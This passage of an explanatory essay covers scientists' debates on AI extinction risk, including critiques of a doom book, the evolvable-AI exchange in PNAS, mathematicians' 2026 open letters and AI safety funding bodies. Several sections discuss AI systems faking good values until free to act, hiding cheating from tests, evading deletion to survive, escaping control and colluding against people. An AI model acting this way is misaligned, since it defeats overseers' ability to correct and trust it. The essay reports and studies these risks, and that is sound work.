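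According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book does not prove its central claim because it leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Three years before the book came out, Grace disputed its kind of reasoning about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. An AI given all of them except a dislike of boredom, for example, might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replied that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. They make small errors across the whole face. Grace also argued that people's values already differ, so rule by an AI whose values were only slightly off might be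 no worse than rule by a stranger.

The reply to Grace is that a system could learn what people value without caring about it, just as a confidence trickster may understand a victim's hopes very well. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that pretends to share its makers' values until it is free to act on others, and that its real values could then be almost anything. Her comparison with faces works only if training doesn't produce such a system. People can check a picture of a face by looking at it, but a model pursuing a high score has a reason to appear to have good values.

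The comparison with evolution is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals. But the book's conclusion also requires that developers will always fail to notice or fix those goals, which the comparison doesn't show. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect a system, test it in unfamiliar situations and start again, though testing is less useful if the system can detect that it is being tested.

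### Whether a superintelligence would win

Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity applies to the last step of the book's argument. Alexander answers that his case doesn't depend on treating it as one. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point AI will pass humans.

That is a fair reply to the complaint about the word, although it assumes continued progress. It doesn't answer another part of Pinker's argument, that any system can learn some facts about the world only through observation and experiment. A more intelligent system might need fewer experiments, but it would still need some. This makes a sudden takeover less plausible, but matters less for a slow one in which people and robots run the experiments.

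Grace adds that humans became powerful by pooling knowledge and effort, not through individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day fetching a pot of water, while an ordinary American can order drinks from across the world by drawing on what billions of other people have worked out. The atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So a single machine somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society.

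This is a good argument against worrying about a single, isolated AI system, but companies can run many copies of one model. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with each other. The Navier–Stokes run used about 10,000 agents, and Christiano expects there could soon be billions. Grace's other points still hold. AI systems may lack money, legal rights and trustworthy reputations. People can decide whether to grant them these things, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story without a villain, people grant them one at a time.

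The remaining question from Lawfare is what people can learn before superintelligence arrives. If AI improves gradually, they may learn from smaller failures, as Korman expects. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on a system too weak to defeat humanity may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody can safely test them on that one beforehand. Neither side can know how much people will learn from the weaker systems, because that depends on how similar those systems are to the first dangerous one.

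The philosopher Will MacAskill, another critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the book claims too much certainty. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything that has to go right will, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin and that he hadn't disputed that figure.

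Both have a point. If a reader gives each of the book's five steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has a 59% chance of being right. That is far from the certainty in the title, but it is also far more risk than anyone would accept from a new aircraft. A critic who finds one doubtful step has refuted the claim that everyone will certainly die, but not the case for great caution.

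### Could AI evolve wants of its own?

Some biologists worry that AI could evolve an urge to survive, as animals did. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, applied Darwin's reasoning to AI. Evolution needs variation among individuals, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well individuals spread, none of which requires living cells.

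In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher brought the idea to the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems spread in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. Systems that avoid deletion would leave more copies in such an environment, even if nobody had programmed them to care about survival.

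They expect such evolution to be fast because an AI system, unlike an animal, would not have to wait for useful mutations. It could pass on what it had learned and improve its descendants by design. According to Stuff, they suggest that a language model could work out what it needs to survive, then find and add the code. They accept that catastrophe is less likely if humans control AI reproduction as a breeder would. A release from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

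Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued for a more relaxed view of AI evolution in *Philosophical Studies*. Boudry restated it in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He says that today's AI systems have been totally domesticated, because people choose which ones to keep and copy. Breeding under human control tends to produce something more like a dog than a wolf. He accepts that evolution in the wild could eventually give AI real drives, after millions of rounds of copying and selection, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

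In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that Boudry agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat and disputes only how close it is. They also argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behaviour. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

His comparison is reassuring only if AI systems, like dogs, can't recognize a test and act tame to pass it. A model that has learned to hide its cheating comes closer to doing this than a dog does, and developers who keep the models that appear best behaved may then be selecting the ones that are best at hiding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a related limit on human control. In the paper's mathematical model, people decide which AI programs get computing resources, but the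 programs themselves determine what their descendants are like.

The two sides could settle part of the dispute by agreeing on what to measure. In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look at the whole system around a model. Without such a test, people can interpret the Hugging Face attack as they like. The agents did escape human control for a while, but evolution takes many generations of inherited change, and this was a single escape.

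Boudry also offers some comfort from biology. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and viruses often become milder. But a parasite needs its hosts and dies if it kills them all. An AI would need people in the same way if it depended on them to run power stations and chip factories, but not if it had its own robots and factories.

### Acting without knowing

When scientists can't agree how likely a disaster is, they often argue about who has to prove their case. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, governments shouldn't put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain.

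Boudry thinks the principle ignores the harm that caution can do. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led countries to burn more fossil fuel and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. In the pandemic, Denmark and the UK limited the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, though COVID caused far more of them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because, unlike extinction, those decisions could be reversed. Boudry recognises this and allows that some risks may be too terrible to take even for enormous benefits. He still doubts whether AI experts know enough about minds and evolution to say that AI poses such a risk.

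Gowers approaches the same uncertainty with arithmetic. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the work would surely be worth doing, because "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million". About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 0.1% of them is 8.2 million, so he must mean a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, such as from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself, to 9.99%, would save an expected 820,000 lives, a tenth as many.

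"Expected" lives are an average over possible outcomes. Most likely the work would make no difference to whether humanity survives, but there would be one chance in a thousand that it saved everyone. Gowers's claim begins with "if", and the result depends on what the work achieves:

| What the work does | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Certainly cuts the risk by 0.1 points | 8.2 million |
| Has one chance in a thousand of cutting it by 0.1 points, and otherwise does nothing | 8,200 |
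| Is equally likely to cut it or raise it by 0.1 points | 0 |
| Has a 40% chance of cutting it by 0.1 points and a 60% chance of raising it by as much | −1.64 million |

The case therefore holds even if mathematicians can do very little, but not if it is doubtful that they would help at all. They might find ways to detect a system that hides its aims, but they might also prove a reassuring theorem about a simplified model, which could lead a company to release a dangerous system sooner.

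Nobody can check the 0.1 points afterwards, since humanity will either survive or not. Even the total risk is a guess, as Hinton admits.

The figure also doesn't account for what else the same people could do. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematics, especially in the short term. He answers that the problem needs everyone who can help, and a number theorist may be able to contribute more by proving theorems than by working on a treaty.

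## Open letters and declarations by scientists

Tsimerman is probably right that a treaty would do more than theorems. But a treaty needs governments, and scientists who want governments to act on AI have mostly written open letters. Names are easy to collect this way, but it is hard to tell from a letter what its signatories believed.

### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its "pause letter" on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but no leading lab paused.

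The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was not addressed to anyone and contained no demands, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without changing anything they did.

The same day, a philosopher and two AI researchers replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They accepted that recent advances might have made a rogue AI more likely, but thought that people using AI could do the same harm sooner. They also distrusted the industry leaders among the signatories, whose proposed rules would strengthen their own companies. If those leaders believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, Lazar and colleagues argued, they should shut down their data centres. The three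 concluded that most signatories must think the danger was some way off, so more urgent problems should come first. That conclusion depends on the danger being distant, which the Royal Society mathematicians disputed three years later.

Campaigners made more specific demands in 2025. In September, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things AI may not do or be used for. In October, FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

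Scientists from outside AI signed all four documents. Among them were three Nobel laureates. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the physicist Giorgio Parisi backed the call for red lines, and the astrophysicist John Mather backed the call for a prohibition. It is hard to calculate what share of the signatures came from scientists outside AI, partly because FLI let anyone sign. The Center for AI Safety divided its signatories into AI scientists and other notable figures, but the second group included a climate scientist alongside company executives and philosophers.

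### What the pause letter's signatories believed

Struckman and Kupiec, two computing students, asked people why they had signed the pause letter. They did the work for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023, and their paper was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory at MIT, 143 emails in all. They received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories, and other people filled in online forms.

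Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

People signed the letter because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to reach the public and others regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Peter Reiner, a professor in a psychiatry department and one of the few contributors from outside computing, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

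FLI's text warned of a threat to humanity, but a large majority of the contributors did not expect an apocalypse. They talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools, was an exception, arguing that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), worried that a system might do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. His textbook discussed this problem and credited Norbert Wiener with raising it, so at least one leading AI researcher had cited Wiener's warning when the safety campaigners had not.

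Only about a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed took part, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Most participants worked in computing. Their answers therefore can't show what share of all signatories doubted the text, let alone what mathematicians thought in 2026. But they show that people may sign a long letter when they agree with little more than its general direction. A shorter text leaves less room for this, though people can still sign a single sentence for different reasons.

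### Three documents from mathematicians in 2026

The first two of the documents below mainly defend mathematics, while the third is about the future of humanity.

| | Leiden Declaration, 2 June | Fields medallists' letter, 11 September | Royal Society letter, 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16 mathematicians and scholars in related fields | 25 Fields medallists | 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society |
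| Addressee | Mathematicians, their organisations, governments and AI companies | None named | Paul Nurse, the society's president |
| Main claim | AI, as companies now develop it, threatens the values and independence of mathematics | The race to solve famous problems undermines understanding | The pace of AI is an emergency for humanity |
| Demand | 23 recommendations, plus standards for companies | Urgent attention to the problem | That the society warn government and the media |
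| Signatures | Over 2,600 in June | Over 7,000 within a week | 42, with about 500 later endorsements |
| What followed | News coverage around the world | A public argument among mathematicians | A conference on 29 October |

The signature totals don't reliably show which cause has more support. The medallists were famous and published three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, while the Royal Society mathematicians restricted their original list to members of one academy. Outsiders on the Leiden list are also hard to count, because people gave their affiliations but not always their subjects. The first few names include a theoretical physicist and a computational scientist. Only the two September letters have original lists made up entirely of mathematicians.

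### The Leiden Declaration

The declaration grew out of a week-long conference in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 people attended, including mathematicians, historians, philosophers and computer scientists. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months drafting the text and consulting colleagues. At least one author, Mateja Jamnik, is a professor of AI at Cambridge.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists five values of mathematics and a threat to each. A proof, for example, should give certainty and explain why a result is true, but AI systems can produce convincing arguments that are wrong. Models often reuse people's ideas without crediting them. Universities might start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, and companies announce results in press releases before anyone can check them. Researchers might choose questions because machines can handle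 them, and neglect deeper ones.

The authors recommended that mathematicians disclose the AI tools they use, list only humans as authors and withdraw from harmful work. They wanted mathematical organisations to insist on peer review and to oppose the training of AI on people's work without consent. They asked governments to regulate the industry and pay for public computing. They also said that companies working with mathematicians should let their employees speak openly about company policy. This would protect employees who warn about extinction, although the authors did not mention that risk.

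More than 150 mathematicians backed the declaration on the first day, according to The Straits Times. Nine days later, Harris (2026) reported more than 2,100 signatures in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the authors, said in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration* that their concerns went "far beyond mathematics itself".

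Michael Harris, one of the authors, soon complained that journalists had misread the text. In *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he objects to Science magazine calling it a "public cry for help". He says the authors had been discussing the release date for more than a month. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture two weeks before that date. Nearly every news story about the declaration mentioned the disproof, nearly all of those led with it, and some strongly suggested that the declaration was a response to it. Harris says that at least some of the authors acted out of outrage and indignation, and that calling this fear is a way of neutralising their criticism. He can't speak for the motives of more than 2,000 signatories, but the dates do suggest that the declaration was planned before OpenAI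 announced the disproof.

The authors did not all agree on what success in mathematics implies. They wrote that the industry assumes skill at proving theorems will extend to general reasoning. But Portegies told a Dutch newspaper, in a remark Harris quotes, that AI's general reasoning improves as it gets better at mathematics. The Royal Society mathematicians would rely on a similar idea in September, so the disagreement is not simply between the two documents.

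### The Fields medallists' letter

The medallists worked much faster than the Leiden group. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that the letter came out of a week of discussion and that the situation seemed too urgent to consult more widely. All four winners from 2010 and all four from 2022 signed. The signatory with the earliest medal is Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978.

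After someone solves a famous problem, the medallists argued, other mathematicians give talks on the solution, simplify it and connect it to older work, until a student can learn it from a textbook. Decades or centuries later, some of the ideas become tools that everyone uses. The medallists feared that this process would break down if AI produced too many answers, because ideas conceived by AI need mathematicians willing to develop them. They wanted mathematicians, companies and society to deal with the problem urgently but did not say how, which may have made it easier for 25 people to agree in a week.

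Later results give some support to this fear and some reason to doubt it. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Geordie Williamson contrasts two AI-assisted results announced by Levent Alpöge. Mathematicians quickly understood the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and learned from it that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later, Alpöge announced a huge advance on Hadamard matrices, which are special grids of 1s and −1s, without indicating how he had reached it.

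Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians have changed what they count as understanding before. For example, they accept the classification of finite simple groups, although no one person can fully absorb the thousands of pages of its proof. They may also need a large group of people to interpret an AI system's proof. But people wrote those thousands of pages over decades and could question one another as they went, whereas AI systems can now produce such proofs faster than people can read them.

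The Economist compared the medallists' fears with old worries about ball-point pens and calculators. In the article, which Hindustan Times carried as *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, the magazine asks whether mathematicians are "talking their own book", meaning arguing in their own interest. They have an interest in keeping their work valuable, but that doesn't make them wrong about what their work is for. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, told the magazine that being flown to the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

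The letter had little visible effect on OpenAI. The day before it came out, according to Mint, the company withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticised it. In October the company consulted an advisory group of mathematicians before publishing its 722 manuscripts, but it was still producing results at the speed the medallists had complained about.

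### Why Gowers didn't sign

Timothy Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. For example, when he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and subtracted each from the next to get 7, 19, 37 and 61. Subtracting again gave 12, 18 and 24, and a third time gave 6 and 6. He noticed that this process ends in a constant whichever power he started with. This didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers covered such sequences years later, he understood them far better than he would have otherwise.

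Gowers objected to the medallists' claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. He thinks mathematicians lie along a spectrum, as he had argued about 25 years earlier in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. It runs from people who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to people who want understanding and solve problems to get it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds, and he did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, and himself, that they have the wrong temperament.

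He had also responded to the Leiden Declaration by setting out his own position on his blog. He insisted that he was not joining an opposing camp, because he worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided.

Tsimerman, who fears extinction from AI, didn't sign the medallists' letter either. Yu Deng signed it, although in July he had described himself as on the more optimistic side. The list of signatories therefore doesn't show how many mathematicians worry about extinction.

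### The Royal Society letter

Five days after the medallists, 42 mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse about "humanity and civilisation". According to Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, they said the leading models had gone within three months from about the level of a strong student to solving open problems at the forefront of research. That may exaggerate the pace a little, because OpenAI's unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, nearly four months before the letter, and no ordinary student could have done that.

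The signatories added that "we must assume there is a significant chance" of superhuman abilities arriving similarly fast, and that people must assume equally rapid progress in other technical fields. This wording commits them to preparing for superhuman AI as a precaution, without predicting that it will arrive.

The fields the mathematicians named include cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and the spread of misinformation. These dangers mostly come from people using AI to do harm, so the mathematicians didn't need a theory about the goals of AI systems to fear them. On human extinction, they cited warnings by former employees of AI companies. They thought waiting until the public could see the danger might leave too little time to act.

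They asked for very little given the emergency, only that the Royal Society use its influence with government and the media. They did not call for a pause or a particular law. This was probably wise, because a number theorist has no special knowledge of how to regulate AI, but Fellows of an academy can reasonably expect its president to read their letter.

Ben Green also invited other mathematicians to support the letter through a companion document, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI*. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the time Times Higher Education first reported on the letter, and another 500 endorsements followed, according to Luckhurst.

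Terence Tao, a corresponding Fellow of the academy, supported the letter. But the organisers had barred anyone with significant involvement with AI companies from signing, and in Green's post Tao says that his collaborations with the industry made him "not eligible". In late May, OpenAI had published a video in which he praised the potential of its products for research, according to The Straits Times. The organisers' rule made the letter more credible, but it also excluded people who knew the models particularly well because they had worked with the companies that built them.

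### What the Royal Society did

The clearest response was *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a conference held on 29 October. About 300 people filled the society's London headquarters, and Plus Maths reports that more than 750 joined online. Jon Keating, who convened the conference with Green, told the Guardian that mathematicians had felt almost besieged by the run of results. The discussion ranged from the future of the profession to recent work in number theory. Keating has wondered whether mathematics might come to resemble particle physics, with hundreds of researchers working together to understand each result.

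Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind. They had asked the society to warn government and the media, but the conference mostly brought mathematicians together to discuss mathematics. Green helped convene the conference and had also announced the letter, so the conference is weak evidence that the society's leadership shared the signatories' alarm. The society followed the conference with a report on 16 November.

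The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which does not mention extinction. Four UK academies, including the Royal Society, had already called for action on existential risk in 2023. The biologists who warned about evolvable AI made their case in a scientific journal, where Boudry could answer them point by point. Readers could check the biologists' argument but couldn't tell from it how many other biologists agreed.

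### Is extinction talk industry hype?

Critics give two reasons why AI companies might want people to talk about extinction. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which may raise the company's value. Fear may also lead governments to write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, and Lazar and colleagues suspected something similar in 2023. Green replies that the mathematicians can judge the speed of development "independently".

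The reply answers the charge of profiteering well, because people with no significant involvement in the industry have little to gain from making its products sound dangerous. Some may want to protect their profession, but that would be a better reason to sign the medallists' letter, since a warning about weapons and pathogens doesn't protect mathematicians' jobs.

It is a weaker defence of the warning itself. The 42 could judge the models' mathematical ability themselves, but they relied on people who had worked inside the companies to judge the danger of extinction.

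The companies also choose which results to announce, so even a mathematician with no financial tie to a company may overestimate its models.

Companies with an interest in AI may still be telling the truth when they warn about it. A company might fear the technology and keep building it because it expects its rivals to continue. Benjamin Kuipers, who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies weren't trying to destroy the world but didn't trust one another enough to pause. Lazar and colleagues thought that executives who believed their own warnings would shut down their data centres. But the companies' behaviour is consistent with both sincere fear in a race and cynical marketing, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings are sincere.

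### How much 42 signatures are worth

Even if every signatory is honest, 42 names may be much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a reader starts by giving a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the danger is real, and thinks each Fellow is twice as likely to sign if it is. If the signatures are independent, each one doubles the odds, and all 42 would raise them to about 230 billion to 1 in favour, enough to settle the matter.

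This is absurd, because the signatories did not reach their views separately. They saw the same mathematical results and read the same warnings, and many knew each other. Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers tend to be alike. They estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the group's size *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two answers. For 42 signatures with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 42/21.5, or about two. Two independent signatures would double the odds twice, raising a 5% chance to about 17%.

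| Correlation between signatories | Equivalent independent signatures | Chance that the danger is real, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.5, another 500 signatures would still leave the chance at about 17%. More signatures from people who have read the same things add almost nothing, but one from somebody with different evidence could matter a good deal.

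The formula is only a rough tool. Survey researchers designed it for averages, not for weighing testimony. The table shows that the result depends heavily on the correlation between the 42, which nobody has measured. The 5% and the doubling are also invented for the example.

The calculation also leaves out the Fellows who refused to sign. Suppose the organisers had asked 100 Fellows, and that each had a 60% chance of signing if the danger was real and a 30% chance if it wasn't. Each signature would still be twice as likely if the danger was real. But the organisers should expect about 60 signatures if it was real and 30 if it wasn't, and 42 is closer to 30. If the Fellows decided independently, the 58 refusals would outweigh the 42 signatures and reduce the reader's 5% to about 0.2%.

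The letter lists who signed, but not how many people declined or were never invited. People who didn't sign aren't necessarily sceptics, since Tao is not a sceptic and his name is also missing.

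## Institutes, grants and meetings that bring scientists into AI safety

Signing a letter about AI risk takes little time, but working on AI safety requires a salary, somewhere to learn the subject and a problem that a newcomer can make progress on. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a researcher recalls explaining *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to colleagues and getting incredulous stares. A year later they still stared, but they also asked, "So what should I do now?" The researcher, who thinks mathematicians mostly fear for their jobs, had no good answer, but several organisations now offer one.

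### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

Tsimerman and Critch announced MAISI in the same week as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with developers of the most advanced models. The first US$10 million came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker with links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Jackson's interview in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, MAISI is also hiring computer scientists and physicists, and is still looking for other funders.

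The institute's first research semester starts in January 2027. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes the institute as similar to a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. When peer review would take too long, members will publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. Tsimerman says the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped".

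Specialists can check a proof on a blog as well as in a journal, but an outside referee might help judge whether a theorem's simplified system resembles a real AI system.

Another difficulty is that Tsimerman forecasts AI will outdo mathematicians by about mid-2028, only 18 months after the first semester begins. If he is right, AI systems could soon prove the institute's theorems themselves. MAISI might still need people to decide what "safe" should mean and to check work by systems they don't yet trust.

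### What mathematicians would work on

Tsimerman wants a way to use the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. Tsimerman (2026) made the case for mathematics in a Time article on 30 November, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*.

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) offers problems specific enough for a newcomer to start on. One comes from a video game in which an AI system was trained to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin showed that the system had learned to go right, not to reach the coin. Levine keeps more problems in a public collection called MAIS, which is separate from MAISI.

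Levine simplifies the game to a single line, with the coin placed at random in a small fraction of training rounds. He asks for a formula for how likely the trained network is to go right when the coin is on the left. The answer could depend on that fraction, on the size of the network and on how the positions are encoded as numbers. For the simplest, linear systems, mathematicians know that the encoding determines the answer, regardless of the network's random starting values. For ordinary networks, the problem is unsolved even with two artificial neurons.

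This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces goals nobody intended. A solution would show when that happens in a toy network, which is still far from predicting what a frontier model will do.

Another of Levine's topics draws on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. A large network has a vast number of settings that fit its training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and training ends up at one of them. Suppose a toy model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. If its error is *a*² + *b*², only settings close to (0, 0) work well, and about 0.008% of the possible settings have an error of at most 0.0001. If the error is *a*²*b*², any setting near either axis works well, and the share is about 5.6%, roughly 700 times as large.

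Singular learning theory predicts that an idealised learner that follows the laws of probability exactly will favour the roomiest of the perfect solutions as it sees more data. Researchers don't yet know whether the usual training methods do the same. Even if they do, the roomiest solution may not be the one the developers wanted.

Critch has worked on cooperation between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that they cooperate, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for the other. Critch supplied a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and Levine asks how large that limit has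 to be. He also warns that AI agents with this ability could collude against people.

### Two British schemes and a cryptographers' institute

The UK government supports similar work through two bodies. One is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) set out ARIA's approach and suggested combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. Before an AI system could run part of an electricity grid, for example, engineers would describe the grid mathematically and list the states it must never enter. The AI system would have to prove that its plan avoids those states, and a simple program would check the proof. But the proof would cover only what the engineers had put in their model, so it would not protect against kinds of failure they hadn't thought of.

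ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million in total. In one, Francis Rhys Ward studies how to uncover information that an AI system has but doesn't report. In another, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester works on verifying safety at the hardware level. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a separate programme meant to build a working prototype of the tools. In August 2026 ARIA moved all this into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. It said the change affected no active funding, so the move is little evidence of whether the research is succeeding.

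The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, is a fund of more than £27 million. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and sometimes more, to researchers in fields ranging from cognitive science to information theory. It also offers access to computing worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025).

The fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as governments and charities. A mathematician who accepts one of its grants might no longer count as independent under the Royal Society letter's test. MAISI's members may face the same problem, because the institute will also work with AI labs.

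| | MAISI | ARIA's small projects | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | US$10 million to start | Up to £500,000 each for 15 projects | Over £27 million in total |
| Main source | Coefficient Giving | UK government | Governments, AI companies and charities |
| Way in | A semester in the Bay Area | Funding for a researcher's own project | Grants, usually up to £1 million, and computing |
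| Results so far | None, since research starts in January 2027 | Projects still under way | Too early to judge by safer AI systems |

Shafi Goldwasser, an adviser to the Alignment Project, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for her work in cryptography. She founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to join her. They plan to recruit from mathematics, economics and law.

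RESI's founders want AI safety to follow the example of cryptography, because testing can find failures but can't show that there are none left. People used to invent codes and patch them when others broke them. Then researchers defined exactly what it means for a code to be secure, and built codes that meet the definition under stated assumptions.

The comparison is weakest at the first step. Cryptographers could define secrecy precisely, for example by requiring that an eavesdropper cannot tell which of two messages was sent. Nobody has a comparable definition of an AI system that does no serious harm to humanity. RESI treats finding such definitions as part of its work, and counts a proof that some kind of safety is impossible as a useful result.

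### Physicists, biologists and social scientists

Mike Winer gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to join the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley with eight employees. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report, says the group is looking for mathematics that would let people predict what an AI system will do. A visiting statistician told Winer that AI systems were solving in hours problems he had expected to work on for years. Winer replied that he had been through that too, and that it had hurt his pride, but that he was much more worried that he and everyone he knew would die.

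Other groups recruit through a scientist's existing skills:

- Timaeus, a research group that works on singular learning theory, uses it to bring in mathematicians, physicists and biologists, and planned a course at the University of Melbourne. The University of Sydney held lectures on the same mathematics in November 2025.
- PIBBSS, whose name stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, helps academics write grant proposals. It aims to get each project 6 to 24 months of independent funding.
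- The Oxford Mathematical Institute passed on an invitation to its students from a mentoring scheme in Cambridge, which offered projects in category theory and logic.

Social scientists can apply to the Alignment Project, whose advisers include a psychologist. But *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites criticism that AI safety has focused on technology and sidelined AI's complex effects on society.

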